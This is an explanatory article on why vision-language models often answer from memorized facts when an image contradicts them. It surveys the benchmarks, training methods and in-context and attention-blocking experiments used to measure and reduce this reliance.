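# Training vision-language models to trust images over memorized facts

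## Images that contradict what a model remembers

Vision-language models are AI systems that take an image and text as input and produce text. People use them to describe photographs, read documents and answer questions about pictures. When a picture shows something unusual, these models often still give the answer that would normally be correct. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a three-legged peacock. Models asked how many legs are visible often answer two. Researchers have tried to correct this with further training, but it is still hard to tell whether that training teaches a model to follow images in general or only to handle the edits it was trained on.

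Two routes lead to an answer about the peacock. A model can recognize the animal and recall how many legs peacocks have, or it can find the legs in the picture and count them. On an ordinary peacock both routes give two, so a perfect score on ordinary pictures is compatible with never having counted anything. Wang and colleagues write the idea as a weighted sum. Without the worked examples that they also put in the prompt, the probability of answer $A$ to question $Q$ about image $I$ is

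$$p(A \mid I, Q) = \sum_{s} p(A \mid I, Q, s)\; p(s \mid I, Q)$$

where $s$ runs over the routes and $p(s \mid I, Q)$ is the weight on each. For the ordinary peacock the weights make no difference. For the three-legged one they decide the outcome: if recall carries a weight of 0.9 and each route works reliably, the model answers "two" nine times in ten.

A model's written reasoning sometimes shows that it is answering from memory rather than from the image. *BaseRSI* (2026), a paper on self-improvement in vision-language models, gives the example of a picture of a three-legged bird. The base model answered that the bird had two legs in nine of ten runs. Its reasoning included the line "the animal is a bird (rhea), which has two legs". Its answer then described one leg planted straight down and one angled to the side, so even its apparent observation of the image matched the number it had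 recalled.

A model's prior is what its training leads it to predict before it processes the image, for instance that strawberries are red. The prior answer is the answer that the prior favours. A conflict image is any image whose content contradicts the prior answer, whether it is a rare photograph or a picture someone made. An altered image is a conflict image made by editing or generation; many papers use the term "counterfactual image". Priors differ somewhat from model to model. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Believing*, found that agreement between models fell below 80%, so they first ask each model the question without any image to learn its prior answer.

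### The parts of a vision-language model

A typical vision-language model has three parts. An image encoder turns each small patch of the picture into a vector. A connector, usually a small network, converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language decoder then takes the converted patches and the question and generates the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In the notation of *LatentLens* (2026), the connector maps each patch vector $\mathbf{v}_i$ to $\mathbf{p}_i = \mathrm{proj}(\mathbf{v}_i)$, and the decoder receives a single sequence of converted patches followed by the vectors for the words of the text. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the same arrangement in the Qwen2.5-VL models, where the patches enter the context like any other token. This design does not make the decoder give the patches more weight than the words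 or than what it learned earlier.

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of open models with 2 billion to 235 billion parameters, whose standard image encoder has about 400 million. The connector merges each two-by-two block of image features into one visual token, so small details can end up with very few tokens. The legs of the bird in *BaseRSI* had only 16 tokens, and when an enlarged view raised that to 280, every run answered three. Some errors that look like pure recall may therefore start with a coarse view of the image.

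The decoder has strong priors mainly because it trains on text first. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the language models underlying Qwen3-VL trained on about 36 trillion tokens. The later stages that add images use roughly 2.2 trillion tokens, some of which are also plain text, and the first of those stages trains only the connector. The decoder therefore learns from text how many legs birds have, long before it receives a picture of one. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) instead describes pre-training on a mix of images and text. This may not remove the problem, since most pictures of birds also show two legs or fewer.

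In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how well models can do visual tasks using what they learn from text alone. They trained language models on text, attached an image encoder, and added a stage in which some models practiced answering visual questions without the images. This blind practice raised the average score on 16 vision benchmarks from 37.3% to 38.2% for one model and from 38.6% to 39.6% for another. Scores rose most on knowledge questions and fell on reading text and charts. Part of the gain may come from learning the answer format early, but Han and colleagues think the models also learned to exploit what they already knew. They also asked commercial models about missing images. A few replied that they saw no image, but Claude Opus 4.1 described an urban street with buildings and trees.

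*Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence with VLMBias, a benchmark consisting largely of images of altered animals, logos, flags and game boards. The five models tested answered every question about the unmodified subjects correctly but failed on most of the altered ones. When Vo and colleagues wrote the subject's name into the altered image, for example "Adidas" on a logo with four stripes, counting accuracy fell by a further 2 to 6 points. The name made recall easier but added no information about the number of stripes.

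### How further training changes the answers

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the correct answers in the training data. For an image $I$, a question $q$ and a correct answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, training minimizes $-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid I, q, y_{<t})$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the model. For the three-legged peacock, the target is "three". The loss has no term for "two", so the probability of "two" falls only because the probabilities of all answers must sum to one.

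Preference optimization uses pairs in which someone has marked one response, or one image, as better than the other. The most common version is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced to avoid training a separate reward model. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

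Here $x$ is the input (image and question), $y_w$ the preferred response ("three"), $y_l$ the rejected one ("two"), $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a fixed copy of the model from before training, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the copy. At the start the model and the copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss falls as the probability of "three" relative to "two" rises above its value in the copy, and pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order get more weight. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) likens the procedure to supervised learning. Both responses in a plain DPO pair belong to the same image, so several later methods add terms that compare images.

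Reinforcement learning needs only a way to check answers. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model samples several answers to one question and a program scores each, say 1 for the right count and 0 otherwise. As *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) sets out, each answer's advantage is its reward $r_i$ compared with the group, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

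$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_k)}$$

If two of eight answers are right, the mean score is 0.25, and each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. *COPO* (2025) describes how training then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. When all eight score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. A strong prior can cause this. A model that wrongly answers "two" nine times in ten will give eight wrong answers in about 43% of groups.

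Distillation trains a student model to reproduce the output probabilities of a teacher model, which carry more information than a single correct answer. Google's Gemma 3 models, for instance, learned from 256 sampled candidates for each token, weighted by the teacher's probabilities. The student can learn from text that the teacher wrote, or it can write its own text and learn to match the teacher's probabilities at each token. The Qwen Team used both methods for its smaller Qwen3 models. The teacher can also be the same model with a better view of the picture, rather than a bigger model.

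All these methods can update either every weight in a model or only a small addition to it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps an original weight matrix $W$ fixed and learns a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. The trained model then uses $W + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 correction has about 131,000 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million. Ma and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on sentences about rare facts.

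### Four distances between training and test

A gain on conflict images is hard to interpret without knowing how closely the test resembles the training data. Suppose one team trains a model on pictures of chickens and peacocks edited to have three legs, and another trains a model on pictures of strawberries recoloured blue. Each team can then test its model at four distances from its training data.

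| Distance | Test after training on three-legged birds | Test after training on blue strawberries |
|---|---|---|
| Same edit and objects, new pictures | Other three-legged chickens and peacocks | Other blue strawberries |
| Same kind of alteration, new objects | A five-legged dog, a one-clawed lobster | A purple banana |
| Held-out kind of alteration | A blue strawberry, a diamond-shaped stop sign | A three-legged peacock |
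| Rare but real photographs | A dog that has lost a leg | A white peacock |

A kind of alteration is the type of fact that an image contradicts, such as the number of parts, colour, shape, size, position or who acts on whom. A held-out kind appears in the test but not in the training data.

Images made from a template are easy to extend to new objects. *HoloCount* (2026), a counting benchmark, lists triplets of object, part and usual count (dog, legs, 4; spider, legs, 8) and uses an image generator to draw counts that are off by one to three. A team could train a model on half of such a list and test it on the other half. This would show whether what the model learned carries over to new objects, but only for counting questions.

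Some held-out kinds of contradiction are further from the training data than others. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, counting, colour and shape all involve facts tied to an object's identity, while direction and spatial relation involve customary poses and layouts. After training on leg counts, success on colours alone would therefore be weaker evidence that a model follows images in general than success on both colours and layouts.

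Benchmarks can also use photographs of rare scenes. Ma and colleagues object that most benchmarks show physically impossible scenes, which test reasoning about the impossible as well as reliance on priors. Their benchmark, ViSiP-Bench, has 4,500 image–question pairs about things that are uncommon but do occur. In one example, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum that comes to 114, and most models output 114. Where a web search found too few photographs, Ma and colleagues added generated images, some in the style of anime or oil painting, so an overall score is only partial evidence about real photographs.

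### Two readings of the same gain

When accuracy on altered images rises after training, the model may have learned to rely more on the image and less on recall. If so, this change should extend to other objects and other kinds of alteration. Alternatively, the model may have learned particular edits, or a habit of giving the unusual answer. Better scores on new pictures with the same edit would fit either explanation.

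The animal pictures in VLMBias show 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals, each with exactly one leg too many. A model could get all 91 right without counting by recalling the usual number of legs and adding one. Varying the size of the change, as *HoloCount* does, would expose this shortcut, and so would including ordinary animals, for which adding one gives the wrong answer. If every altered picture comes from a generator and every ordinary one from a camera, a model can also learn to give unusual answers only when the texture looks generated. Wang and colleagues guard against this confound in their tests by producing the ordinary images with the same generator as the altered ones, Google's Gemini.

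In *Beyond Perception Errors*, Alam (2026) trained two Qwen2.5-VL models on computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with GRPO, and tested them on VLMBias. Both models started at 0% on the altered animals. The 3-billion-parameter model reached 34.6% with supervised fine-tuning and 23.1% with GRPO, and the 7-billion-parameter model reached 21.8% and 22.2%, respectively. These gains are meaningful because the models were trained on simple drawings and tested on photo-realistic animals. Accuracy changed little on counting questions without a misleading prior, which is evidence against the models having simply learned to give unusual answers. But gains on subjects other than animals were smaller and less consistent. The models seem to have become better at counting legs, which is a much narrower skill than following images in general.

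A second experiment by Alam shows how training can form a habit. Models saw finished board games and had to name the winner or loser under either the standard rule or an inverse rule, such as one where three in a row loses. Training on one rule raised accuracy for that rule but lowered accuracy for the opposite rule below the untrained model's level, though the drop was smaller with GRPO than with supervised fine-tuning. Training on both rules in tic-tac-toe and Reversi improved results on two games the models had not trained on, Connect Four and Dots and Boxes. The experiment changed the wording of the rule and not the picture, so its results apply to altered images only by analogy, but they are still a reason to be wary of training only on exceptions.

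## How often current models answer from memory

Several groups have measured how often models without special training answer from memory, which provides a baseline for judging gains from training. In tests from 2026, leading public models gave the memorized answer to roughly a quarter to a half of questions about images that contradicted it. The rate depends heavily on what the image changes and how the question is worded.

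### Extra legs, stripes and chimneys

VLMBias, a 2025 benchmark by Vo and colleagues, has 464 pictures at three resolutions each, for a total of 1,392 images. Image generators made the animals and logos, computer code drew the rest, and people threw out any picture that looked poor or debatable. The questions are neutral, for example "How many legs does this animal have?" The main test covered five models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

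| Domain | What the pictures show | Images | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | Birds and mammals with one extra leg | 273 | 2.1% |
| Logos | Car and shoe logos with the wrong number of stripes, circles or points | 207 | 6.1% |
| Flags | One star or stripe too many or too few | 120 | 9.3% |
| Chess pieces | A starting position with one piece missing or replaced | 144 | 26.3% |
| Game boards | One row or column too many or too few | 84 | 2.3% |
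| Optical illusions | Classic illusions, and versions with the opposite answer | 396 | 50.9% |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 168 | 22.4% |

Average accuracy over the seven domains was 17.05%, and 75.7% of answers were the prior answer. These averages combine different kinds of test. Half of the illusion pictures are unmodified, and accuracy on the modified half was only 23.7%. In the patterned grids, the misleading expectation comes from neighbouring cells, not memory. The models answered fewer than one in ten questions correctly on animals, logos and flags, which are the cleanest tests of recall.

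Some of the pictures also contain details that are hard to count. Accuracy was 0.4% on car logos and 17.6% on shoe logos, which usually take up more of the picture. A standard Go board has 19 lines in each direction, and the models got none of the altered boards right. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96% on the benchmark. But difficulty does not explain all of the errors. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds, leaving the number of legs or stripes unchanged, accuracy rose to 38.1% and the share of answers that matched the memorized fact fell to 35.1%.

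The models did similarly on yes-or-no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", answering correctly for 25.1% of the altered images, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The later models GPT-5 and Grok-4 behaved much like the first five. Molmo-72B and Moondream-2B, which were explicitly trained to count, averaged 36.0% on the main counting questions, so training on ordinary counting may help somewhat, even without conflict images.

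*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark designed to make the counting easy. It has 554 pairs of images that cover 379 subjects in 17 categories. For each pair, Google's Nano Banana image generator drew an ordinary picture, such as a parrot with two legs, and then edited it to show an unusual number, such as four, while keeping the rest of the scene the same. Most of the counts are small, and people checked every pair. In the main test, the model chooses among four numbers, which always include the usual count and the true one.

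Across 16 models, mean accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary images to 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, but those figures are majority votes of 25 people who had passed a screening test, so one person answering quickly would probably do a little worse. The models gave the usual count for 39.1% of the altered images and another wrong number for 11.4%, so the usual count made up 77% of their errors. If the errors had been spread evenly across the three wrong options, that share would have been a third.

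Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on the ordinary images, 96.9%, but only 47.5% on the altered ones. Two open-weight models did better on the altered images, with Gemma-4-31B reaching 64.6% and Qwen3.8-27B 62.1%. GPT-5.6 Luna, the other closed model, also scored below the best open ones. Alzahrani and colleagues measured all of these scores with extended reasoning switched off. Turning it on in four open models raised their mean accuracy by only 3.8 points, but they did not try it on the two closed models, which may be able to score higher.

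Some edits misled the models much more than others. The models were 20% accurate on altered insects and other crawling creatures, the hardest category, and 82% accurate on altered buildings. Real cottages differ in how many chimneys they have, so the models' prior may be weaker for buildings. Removing a part misled the models more than adding one. They gave the usual count for 64% to 67% of images with parts missing and for 22% to 36% of images with parts added.

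A model that gives the usual count may not have recalled it. If it answers "four" about a five-legged dog, it may have remembered the number or overlooked a leg. For a three-legged dog, the same answer includes a leg that is not in the picture, so the high rate of this error when parts are missing points more towards recall. But a model that sees the legs only vaguely might also guess the usual number. These benchmarks measure how often models make such errors, but finding the cause takes other experiments.

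### Colours, sizes and the wording of the question

Changes of colour and size cause models much less trouble. *Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) introduced Visual CounterFact, a dataset built from web images of single objects on white backgrounds. For the colour task, software changed an object's hue but kept its texture and shading, producing images such as a blue strawberry. For the size task, it rescaled objects and lined them up so that, for example, a fly appears larger than a strawberry. The dataset has 575 ordinary and 575 altered images for colour, and 877 of each for size.

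Golovanevsky and colleagues tested three models with about 7 billion parameters each (LLaVA-Next, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro). On colour questions such as "What color is this strawberry?", the models were 82% to 84% accurate on altered images and 82% to 87% accurate on ordinary ones. On size questions, they were 82% to 94% accurate on altered images and 88% to 98% accurate on ordinary ones. Many of the colour errors were about shade, such as gold against orange. These models are older and smaller than most in CounterCount, yet they rarely gave the memorized answer. The task is probably easier because a colour fills the whole object, whereas an extra leg takes up a small part of the picture and the model has to count to notice it.

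The same models also made the opposite mistake, relying on the image when the question was about strawberries in general. When shown a blue strawberry, they answered "What color are most strawberries?" correctly 38% to 47% of the time, compared with 84% to 87% when shown an ordinary picture. Training that only teaches a model to trust the image could make this mistake more common.

Wording can also push a model towards the memorized answer. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts that bring up the usual fact before asking about the picture (*Seeing What Is Actually There*). Their benchmark, PriVE-Bench, has 1,469 altered images in five domains: missing parts, unusual counts, fashion logos, common objects with unusual attributes, and brain scans. In the scans, the tumour region comes from a different type of MRI image than the tissue around it. GPT-5's score fell from 78.3% on the original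 images to 46.7% on the altered ones, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 70.7% to 46.6%. The score of the open model Qwen3-VL-8B fell further, from 81.3% to 31.6%.

PriVE-Bench sorts answers into correct, prior-following and other. Both closed models gave prior-following answers about 51% of the time, which the benchmark calls the prior-following error rate, and only about 2% of their answers were classed as other. These numbers probably overstate how often the models would fail in ordinary use, because the prompt reminds them of the wrong answer. The scores on the original images also show that some questions were hard even without a conflict between the image and memory. Seven of the eight models improved when they saw the original and altered images together, including GPT-5, which gained 7.8 points.

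*Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, November 2026) tests models on stranger scenes, such as a black banana or a burning ice cube, using 4,698 multiple-choice questions about generated pictures. The best closed model got about 60% right, and people got 96%. Some questions ask only what kind of object is present, which need not contradict any prior, so the model's error rate of about 40% doesn't measure how often it answers from memory.

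### Ruling out other explanations

A model can fail on a conflict image for reasons unrelated to recall. It may not recognize the object, or it may avoid any statement that contradicts common sense, even when the prompt states it outright. It can also succeed by luck if it never knew the usual fact. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *VLind-Bench*, check for these possibilities before they score reliance on the prior. One of their cases is a picture of the Statue of Liberty holding a sword, and it has four stages:

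1. With an ordinary picture, the model must know that the statue holds a torch and not a sword.
2. With the altered picture, it must recognize that the statue is there and that an umbrella is not.
3. With the altered picture and a sentence that describes the sword, it must accept that the statue holds a sword.
4. With the altered picture alone, it must accept the same thing.

At each stage the model has to judge one true and one false statement correctly. The final score counts only the cases in which the model got as far as the last stage:

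$$S_{\mathrm{LP}} = \frac{\text{cases that pass all four stages}}{\text{cases that pass the first three stages}}$$

This filter can change scores considerably. Two older open models, LLaVA-1.5 13B and InstructBLIP 7B, both got about 21% of cases right when scored on the last question alone. Among the cases that passed the first three stages, LLaVA scored 42.0% and InstructBLIP 14.6%, so the two models relied on priors to very different degrees despite their similar raw accuracy. The filter also leaves fewer cases to score. The benchmark has 302 cases and 2,576 images, but LLaVA-1.5 13B reached the last stage in at most about a quarter of the cases.

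GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, scored 89.8% on VLind-Bench, far above any score in VLMBias. Much of the difference may be because the VLind-Bench prompt includes an instruction to forget common sense, and because recognizing a sword doesn't require counting.

### Measuring each model against its own prior

When Ma and colleagues published ViSiP-Bench in October 2026, they criticized earlier benchmarks for setting one prior answer for all models, although agreement between models is below 80%. Models could also answer more than 15% of the items in existing benchmarks correctly without an image. Some of these answers were lucky guesses, and others came from questions that gave a hint, such as "What is unusual about the color of the rose in this image?" In other cases, the unusual answer was already the model's prior answer, as with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, whose prior answer for the color of dolphins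 was pink. Ordinary accuracy counts all of these as successes, so it overstates how faithful models are to the image.

To build the new benchmark, Ma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 list 200 common expectations in each of six areas: physical properties, time and space, science and mathematics, customs and culture, psychology, and the functions of objects. The model then proposed three real exceptions to each expectation. Annotators wrote the 4,500 four-option questions about images of these exceptions, and reviewers rejected any wording that hinted at something odd.

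Each model answers every question twice, once without the image and once with it. The prompt is the same both times and asks for a best guess if no image is visible. Let $a_{B,i}$ be the model's answer to question $i$ without the image, $a_{V,i}$ its answer with the image, and $a_i^*$ the correct answer. The prior adherence rate (PAR) is the share of conflicts in which the model keeps its first answer:

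$$\mathrm{PAR} = \frac{\sum_{i:\,a_{B,i}\neq a_i^*} \mathbf{1}[a_{V,i}=a_{B,i}]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[a_{B,i}\neq a_i^*]}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Filtered accuracy uses the same questions but counts correct answers:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{filtered}} = \frac{\sum_{i:\,a_{B,i}\neq a_i^*} \mathbf{1}[a_{V,i}=a_i^*]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[a_{B,i}\neq a_i^*]}$$

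Suppose a model answers ten questions without the image and gets two right. Excluding those two leaves eight conflicts. With the image, the model keeps its old answer on three, switches to the correct answer on four, and switches to a different wrong answer on one. Its prior adherence rate is 3/8, or 37.5%, and its filtered accuracy is 4/8, or 50%. If it also got the two excluded questions right with the image, its ordinary accuracy would be 6/10, or 60%.

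The third measure, visual information gain (VIG), uses the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. It first converts a probability $p$ into log-odds, the logarithm of the odds: $L(p) = \ln\frac{p+\epsilon}{1-p+\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon = 10^{-7}$ prevents division by zero. If the probability is $p_B$ without the image and $p_V$ with it, then

$$\mathrm{VIG} = L(p_V) - L(p_B)$$

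A rise from 5% to 60% gives a gain of about 3.4. A large gain does not guarantee a correct answer. A gain of 10 multiplies the odds by about 22,000, but an answer that started with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would reach only about 18%. Ma and colleagues report this measure only for open models because closed models do not provide the probabilities needed to calculate it.

The three closed models had three of the four lowest adherence rates among the 24 models tested:

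| Model | Prior adherence rate | Filtered accuracy | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26.0% | 69.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28.6% | 68.0% | 3.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.4% | 65.9% | 3.7% |

Nearly nine in ten of the models' errors repeated the answer they had given without the image. Adherence was highest in science and mathematics, at 35% to 38%, and close to its lowest for physical properties, at 12% to 13%. The results by area do not quite match the overall results. GPT-5.5's rates in the six areas average 19.0%, 7 points below its overall rate. InternVL3.5-2B's average nearly matches its overall rate, so unequal area sizes, which should affect both models, do not easily explain the gap. Small differences between models may therefore not be meaningful.

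Asking Qwen3-VL-8B to reason step by step raised its adherence to memorized facts from 42.7% to 47.7%, whereas reasoning helped slightly in CounterCount. In VLMBias, accuracy on a subset of the questions rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer, then declined. It is not yet clear when reasoning helps a model to follow an image.

### Whether larger models do better

Prior adherence improves with scale in Ma and colleagues' results, although they conclude that it does not. The table gives the rates for the six open model families, with sizes in billions of parameters (B).

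| Family | Prior adherence rate by model size |
|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 51.5% (2B), 47.2% (8B), 38.6% (14B), 30.0% (38B) |
| InternVL3 | 62.8% (2B), 48.4% (14B), 36.8% (38B), 37.0% (78B) |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 63.2% (3B), 55.4% (7B), 42.8% (32B), 37.0% (72B) |
| Qwen3-VL | 59.4% (2B), 51.1% (4B), 42.7% (8B) |
| Qwen3.5 | 55.6% (2B), 51.2% (9B), 39.3% (27B) |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 72.1% (0.5B), 67.1% (7B), 59.5% (72B) |

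Only the step from 38 to 78 billion parameters in InternVL3 brings no improvement, though filtered accuracy still rises from 56.5% to 61.3%. In the paper's detailed results, larger models within every family follow their priors less often in all six areas at each step up in size. This contradicts the paper's statement that larger models adhere more strongly to their priors in several areas.

Size alone has not solved the problem, since even the best open model kept its prior answer in 30% of cases where the image conflicted with it. Ma and colleagues also found that larger models have more items on which the image strongly shifts the probabilities, but not fewer items on which it barely shifts them. A newer model family is not always better than an older one at similar size. For example, Qwen3.5-9B had a higher rate of adherence to its prior answers than Qwen3-VL-8B.

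Other benchmarks give mixed results on model size. In CounterCount, larger models did better on altered images in every open family except Gemma-3. In VLind-Bench, InstructBLIP's score rose from 14.6% at 7 billion parameters to 57.8% at 13 billion, but LLaVA-NEXT scored slightly lower at 72 billion than at 34 billion. Vo and colleagues found that larger Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL models gave the memorized answer more often than smaller ones. But Qwen2.5-VL improved with size on ViSiP-Bench, so the effect of size seems to depend on the test as well as the model.

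### Generated pictures and the newest models

Most conflict images in these benchmarks come from image generators, which also have priors. When Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi logo with five rings, it often drew the usual four. Wang and colleagues also had difficulty generating unambiguous altered images, though they rejected some pictures only because they were unclear or of poor quality. A benchmark made this way includes only contradictions that a generator managed to draw, which may differ from those that occur in real life. Sun and colleagues add that editing can leave visible traces, which a model may react to instead of the content.

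Photographs would avoid these problems, but it is very hard to photograph two scenes that differ only in the number of legs on an animal. ViSiP-Bench includes some photographs, but Ma and colleagues do not say how many or give a separate score for them.

Most of these benchmarks also lack results for the newest public models. The most recent closed models in CounterCount, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, date from June and July 2026. Later models have scores on ordinary counting. In the *Object Counting Benchmark* (2026) from the computer-vision company Roboflow, updated in November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 92.8%, Gemini 4 Neon 92.3% and GPT-6.2 Sol 88.3%. The models in CounterCount averaged a similar 91.6% on ordinary images but scored 42 points lower on altered ones. The newest models may do better on altered images, but their ordinary counting scores cannot establish that.

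## Whether models fail to see the alteration or fail to use it

A model may say that a three-legged peacock has two legs because it failed to detect the third. In that case it needs better perception, for example through a sharper image encoder, more tokens per image or practice at counting. If the model detected the third leg but answered from memory anyway, training only has to teach it to base its answer on the image.

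*Seeing is not Enough* (2026) defines both faults formally. Let $e(I)$ be the evidence that a model extracts from image $I$, and let $\mathcal{P}$ be the correct procedure for deriving an answer from that evidence, here counting the visible legs. A perceptual failure occurs when $e(I)$ lacks the fact needed to answer the question. A process failure occurs when $e(I)$ contains that fact but the model's answer $\hat{A}$ differs from $\mathcal{P}(e(I), Q, d)$, where $Q$ is the question and $d$ the decision it calls for. Researchers cannot observe $e(I)$ directly, so they have looked for signs of it by changing the prompt, blocking parts of the image inside the model, and reading or swapping the model's internal states.

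### Worked examples in the prompt

Putting solved examples in the prompt does not change a model's weights. If a few examples are enough to make a model count a peacock's legs correctly, it could probably already see and count them. Wang and colleagues based their October 2026 study on this reasoning and used five tasks: counting an animal's legs, naming its colour, naming the shape of a traffic sign, saying which way an object faces, and saying where one object is relative to another. The test had 650 ordinary and 510 altered images.

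Each prompt contained up to 32 examples from the same task, and each query appeared with ten different sets of examples. Where they could, Wang and colleagues balanced each set across the possible answers and between ordinary and altered images, so a model could gain little by copying the most frequent answer or always giving an unusual one.

With 16 examples, Qwen3-VL-235B's accuracy rose 27.2 points on altered images and 2.9 points on ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on altered images and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones, where it had started at 86.9% and so had room to improve. If the examples had only taught the answer format, accuracy should have risen on both kinds of image.

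| Task | Change on altered images (235B) | Change on ordinary images (235B) |
|---|---|---|
| Counting legs | +29.4 | −6.3 |
| Colour | +18.9 | +2.3 |
| Shape | +15.6 | +0.2 |
| Direction | +39.8 | +3.0 |
| Spatial relation | +12.3 | +2.9 |

The task results, weighted by number of images, average +22.6 and +1.0 points. These averages are somewhat below the paper's totals but show the same contrast. The large gain on direction is the hardest to interpret, because all the altered images in that task show objects facing up or down and none of the ordinary ones do. The task therefore tests rare orientations more than beliefs about particular objects.

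Accuracy on ordinary counting images fell by 7.0 points for the 32B model, which suggests a tradeoff. Recalling that dogs have four legs gives the right answer for an ordinary dog, so a model that switches to an unreliable count will sometimes introduce an error. But the size of this drop is hard to establish because the paper's numbers conflict. With 110 altered and 90 ordinary counting images, the changes in the table would raise the 235B model's overall counting accuracy by about 13 points, but the reported rise is 18.1. That rise would require a small gain on ordinary images, so the drop in accuracy on them is less certain than the gain on altered ones.

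Control experiments on counting with the 32B model show that the content of the examples matters:

| Examples in the prompt | Counting accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 32.1% |
| 16 animals with leg counts | 54.4% |
| The same examples with blank images | 28.4% |
| 16 drawings with counts of plain shapes | 43.5% |
| 16 animals with their colours | 34.6% |
| 16 traffic signs with their shapes | 25.2% |

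Showing models examples of animals in unexpected colours did little to help them count legs. If the examples had made the models generally more likely to trust the image, they should have helped more. Training may carry over differently because it changes the weights, but this result is a reason not to assume that training on one kind of alteration will help with another.

Warning a model helps much less than the counting examples did. When Alzahrani and colleagues told models that some images were digitally altered and that they should count only what they saw, mean accuracy on altered images rose by 4.3 points, to 53.8%. Wang and colleagues instead added a reminder of the usual count to the question, such as "Dogs typically have 4 legs." Without examples, the reminder lowered accuracy from 33.0% to 28.9%, but adding 16 examples still raised it by 22.1 points.

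The effect on other model families is less clear. According to the paper's summary, five models with roughly 30 billion parameters gained 9.7 to 30.3 points overall, including 18.3 for InternVL3.5-38B and 15.5 for Qwen2.5-VL-32B. But in the results by task, neither of those two models gains more than 6.2 points on anything, and their counting accuracy stays at about 30%. Gemma-4-31B improved from 42.0% to 76.4% on the same counting questions. Vo and colleagues had earlier found little benefit from examples. Wang and colleagues attribute this to too few examples with too little variety in the answers, but the choice of model may also matter.

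### Blocking the parts of the image that prompt recall

Wang and colleagues also tested the explanation by examining the model's internals. Each layer of the language decoder has several attention heads that move information between tokens. Each head gives every earlier token a weight that sets how much that token contributes.

Wang and colleagues used LatentLens, which matches each image token with words of similar meaning, to find which tokens bring up the memorized fact. In the peacock picture, tokens that match "peacock" are prior cues, because they support the recalled answer, and tokens that match "leg" are grounding cues. In a sample of 200 counting images, 12.3% of the tokens were prior cues and 8.4% were grounding cues. They then blocked the answer from drawing on the prior cues. As a control, they blocked the same number of randomly chosen tokens that were neither kind of cue.

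| Model and task | Nothing blocked | Random tokens blocked | Prior cues blocked | 16 examples, nothing blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B, counting | 32.1% | 28.2% | 46.3% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, colour | 80.3% | 83.8% | 95.3% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, shape | 86.4% | 79.2% | 92.6% | 94.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B, counting | 40.9% | 36.5% | 58.8% | 73.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B, colour | 82.5% | 82.5% | 91.7% | 92.8% |
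| Gemma-4-31B, shape | 92.6% | 92.1% | 95.8% | 99.1% |

These scores combine ordinary and altered images. Blocking tokens adds no information, so the newly correct answers must come from evidence the model already had. The experiment may understate the effect of recall, because the block applies only while the model generates its answer. By then the question's tokens have already taken in information from the whole image, and they can still pass on that the animal is a peacock. On ordinary images, where recall gives the right answer, blocking the prior cues lowered the Qwen model's score by between 0.7 and 4.7 points.

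The examples in the prompt seem to work similarly. With 16 examples, all four models examined gave less weight to prior cues and more to grounding cues when answering. When Wang and colleagues kept the examples but blocked the grounding cues, the Qwen model's counting accuracy fell from 54.4% to 24.3%, so the improved answers depended on the parts of the picture that show legs.

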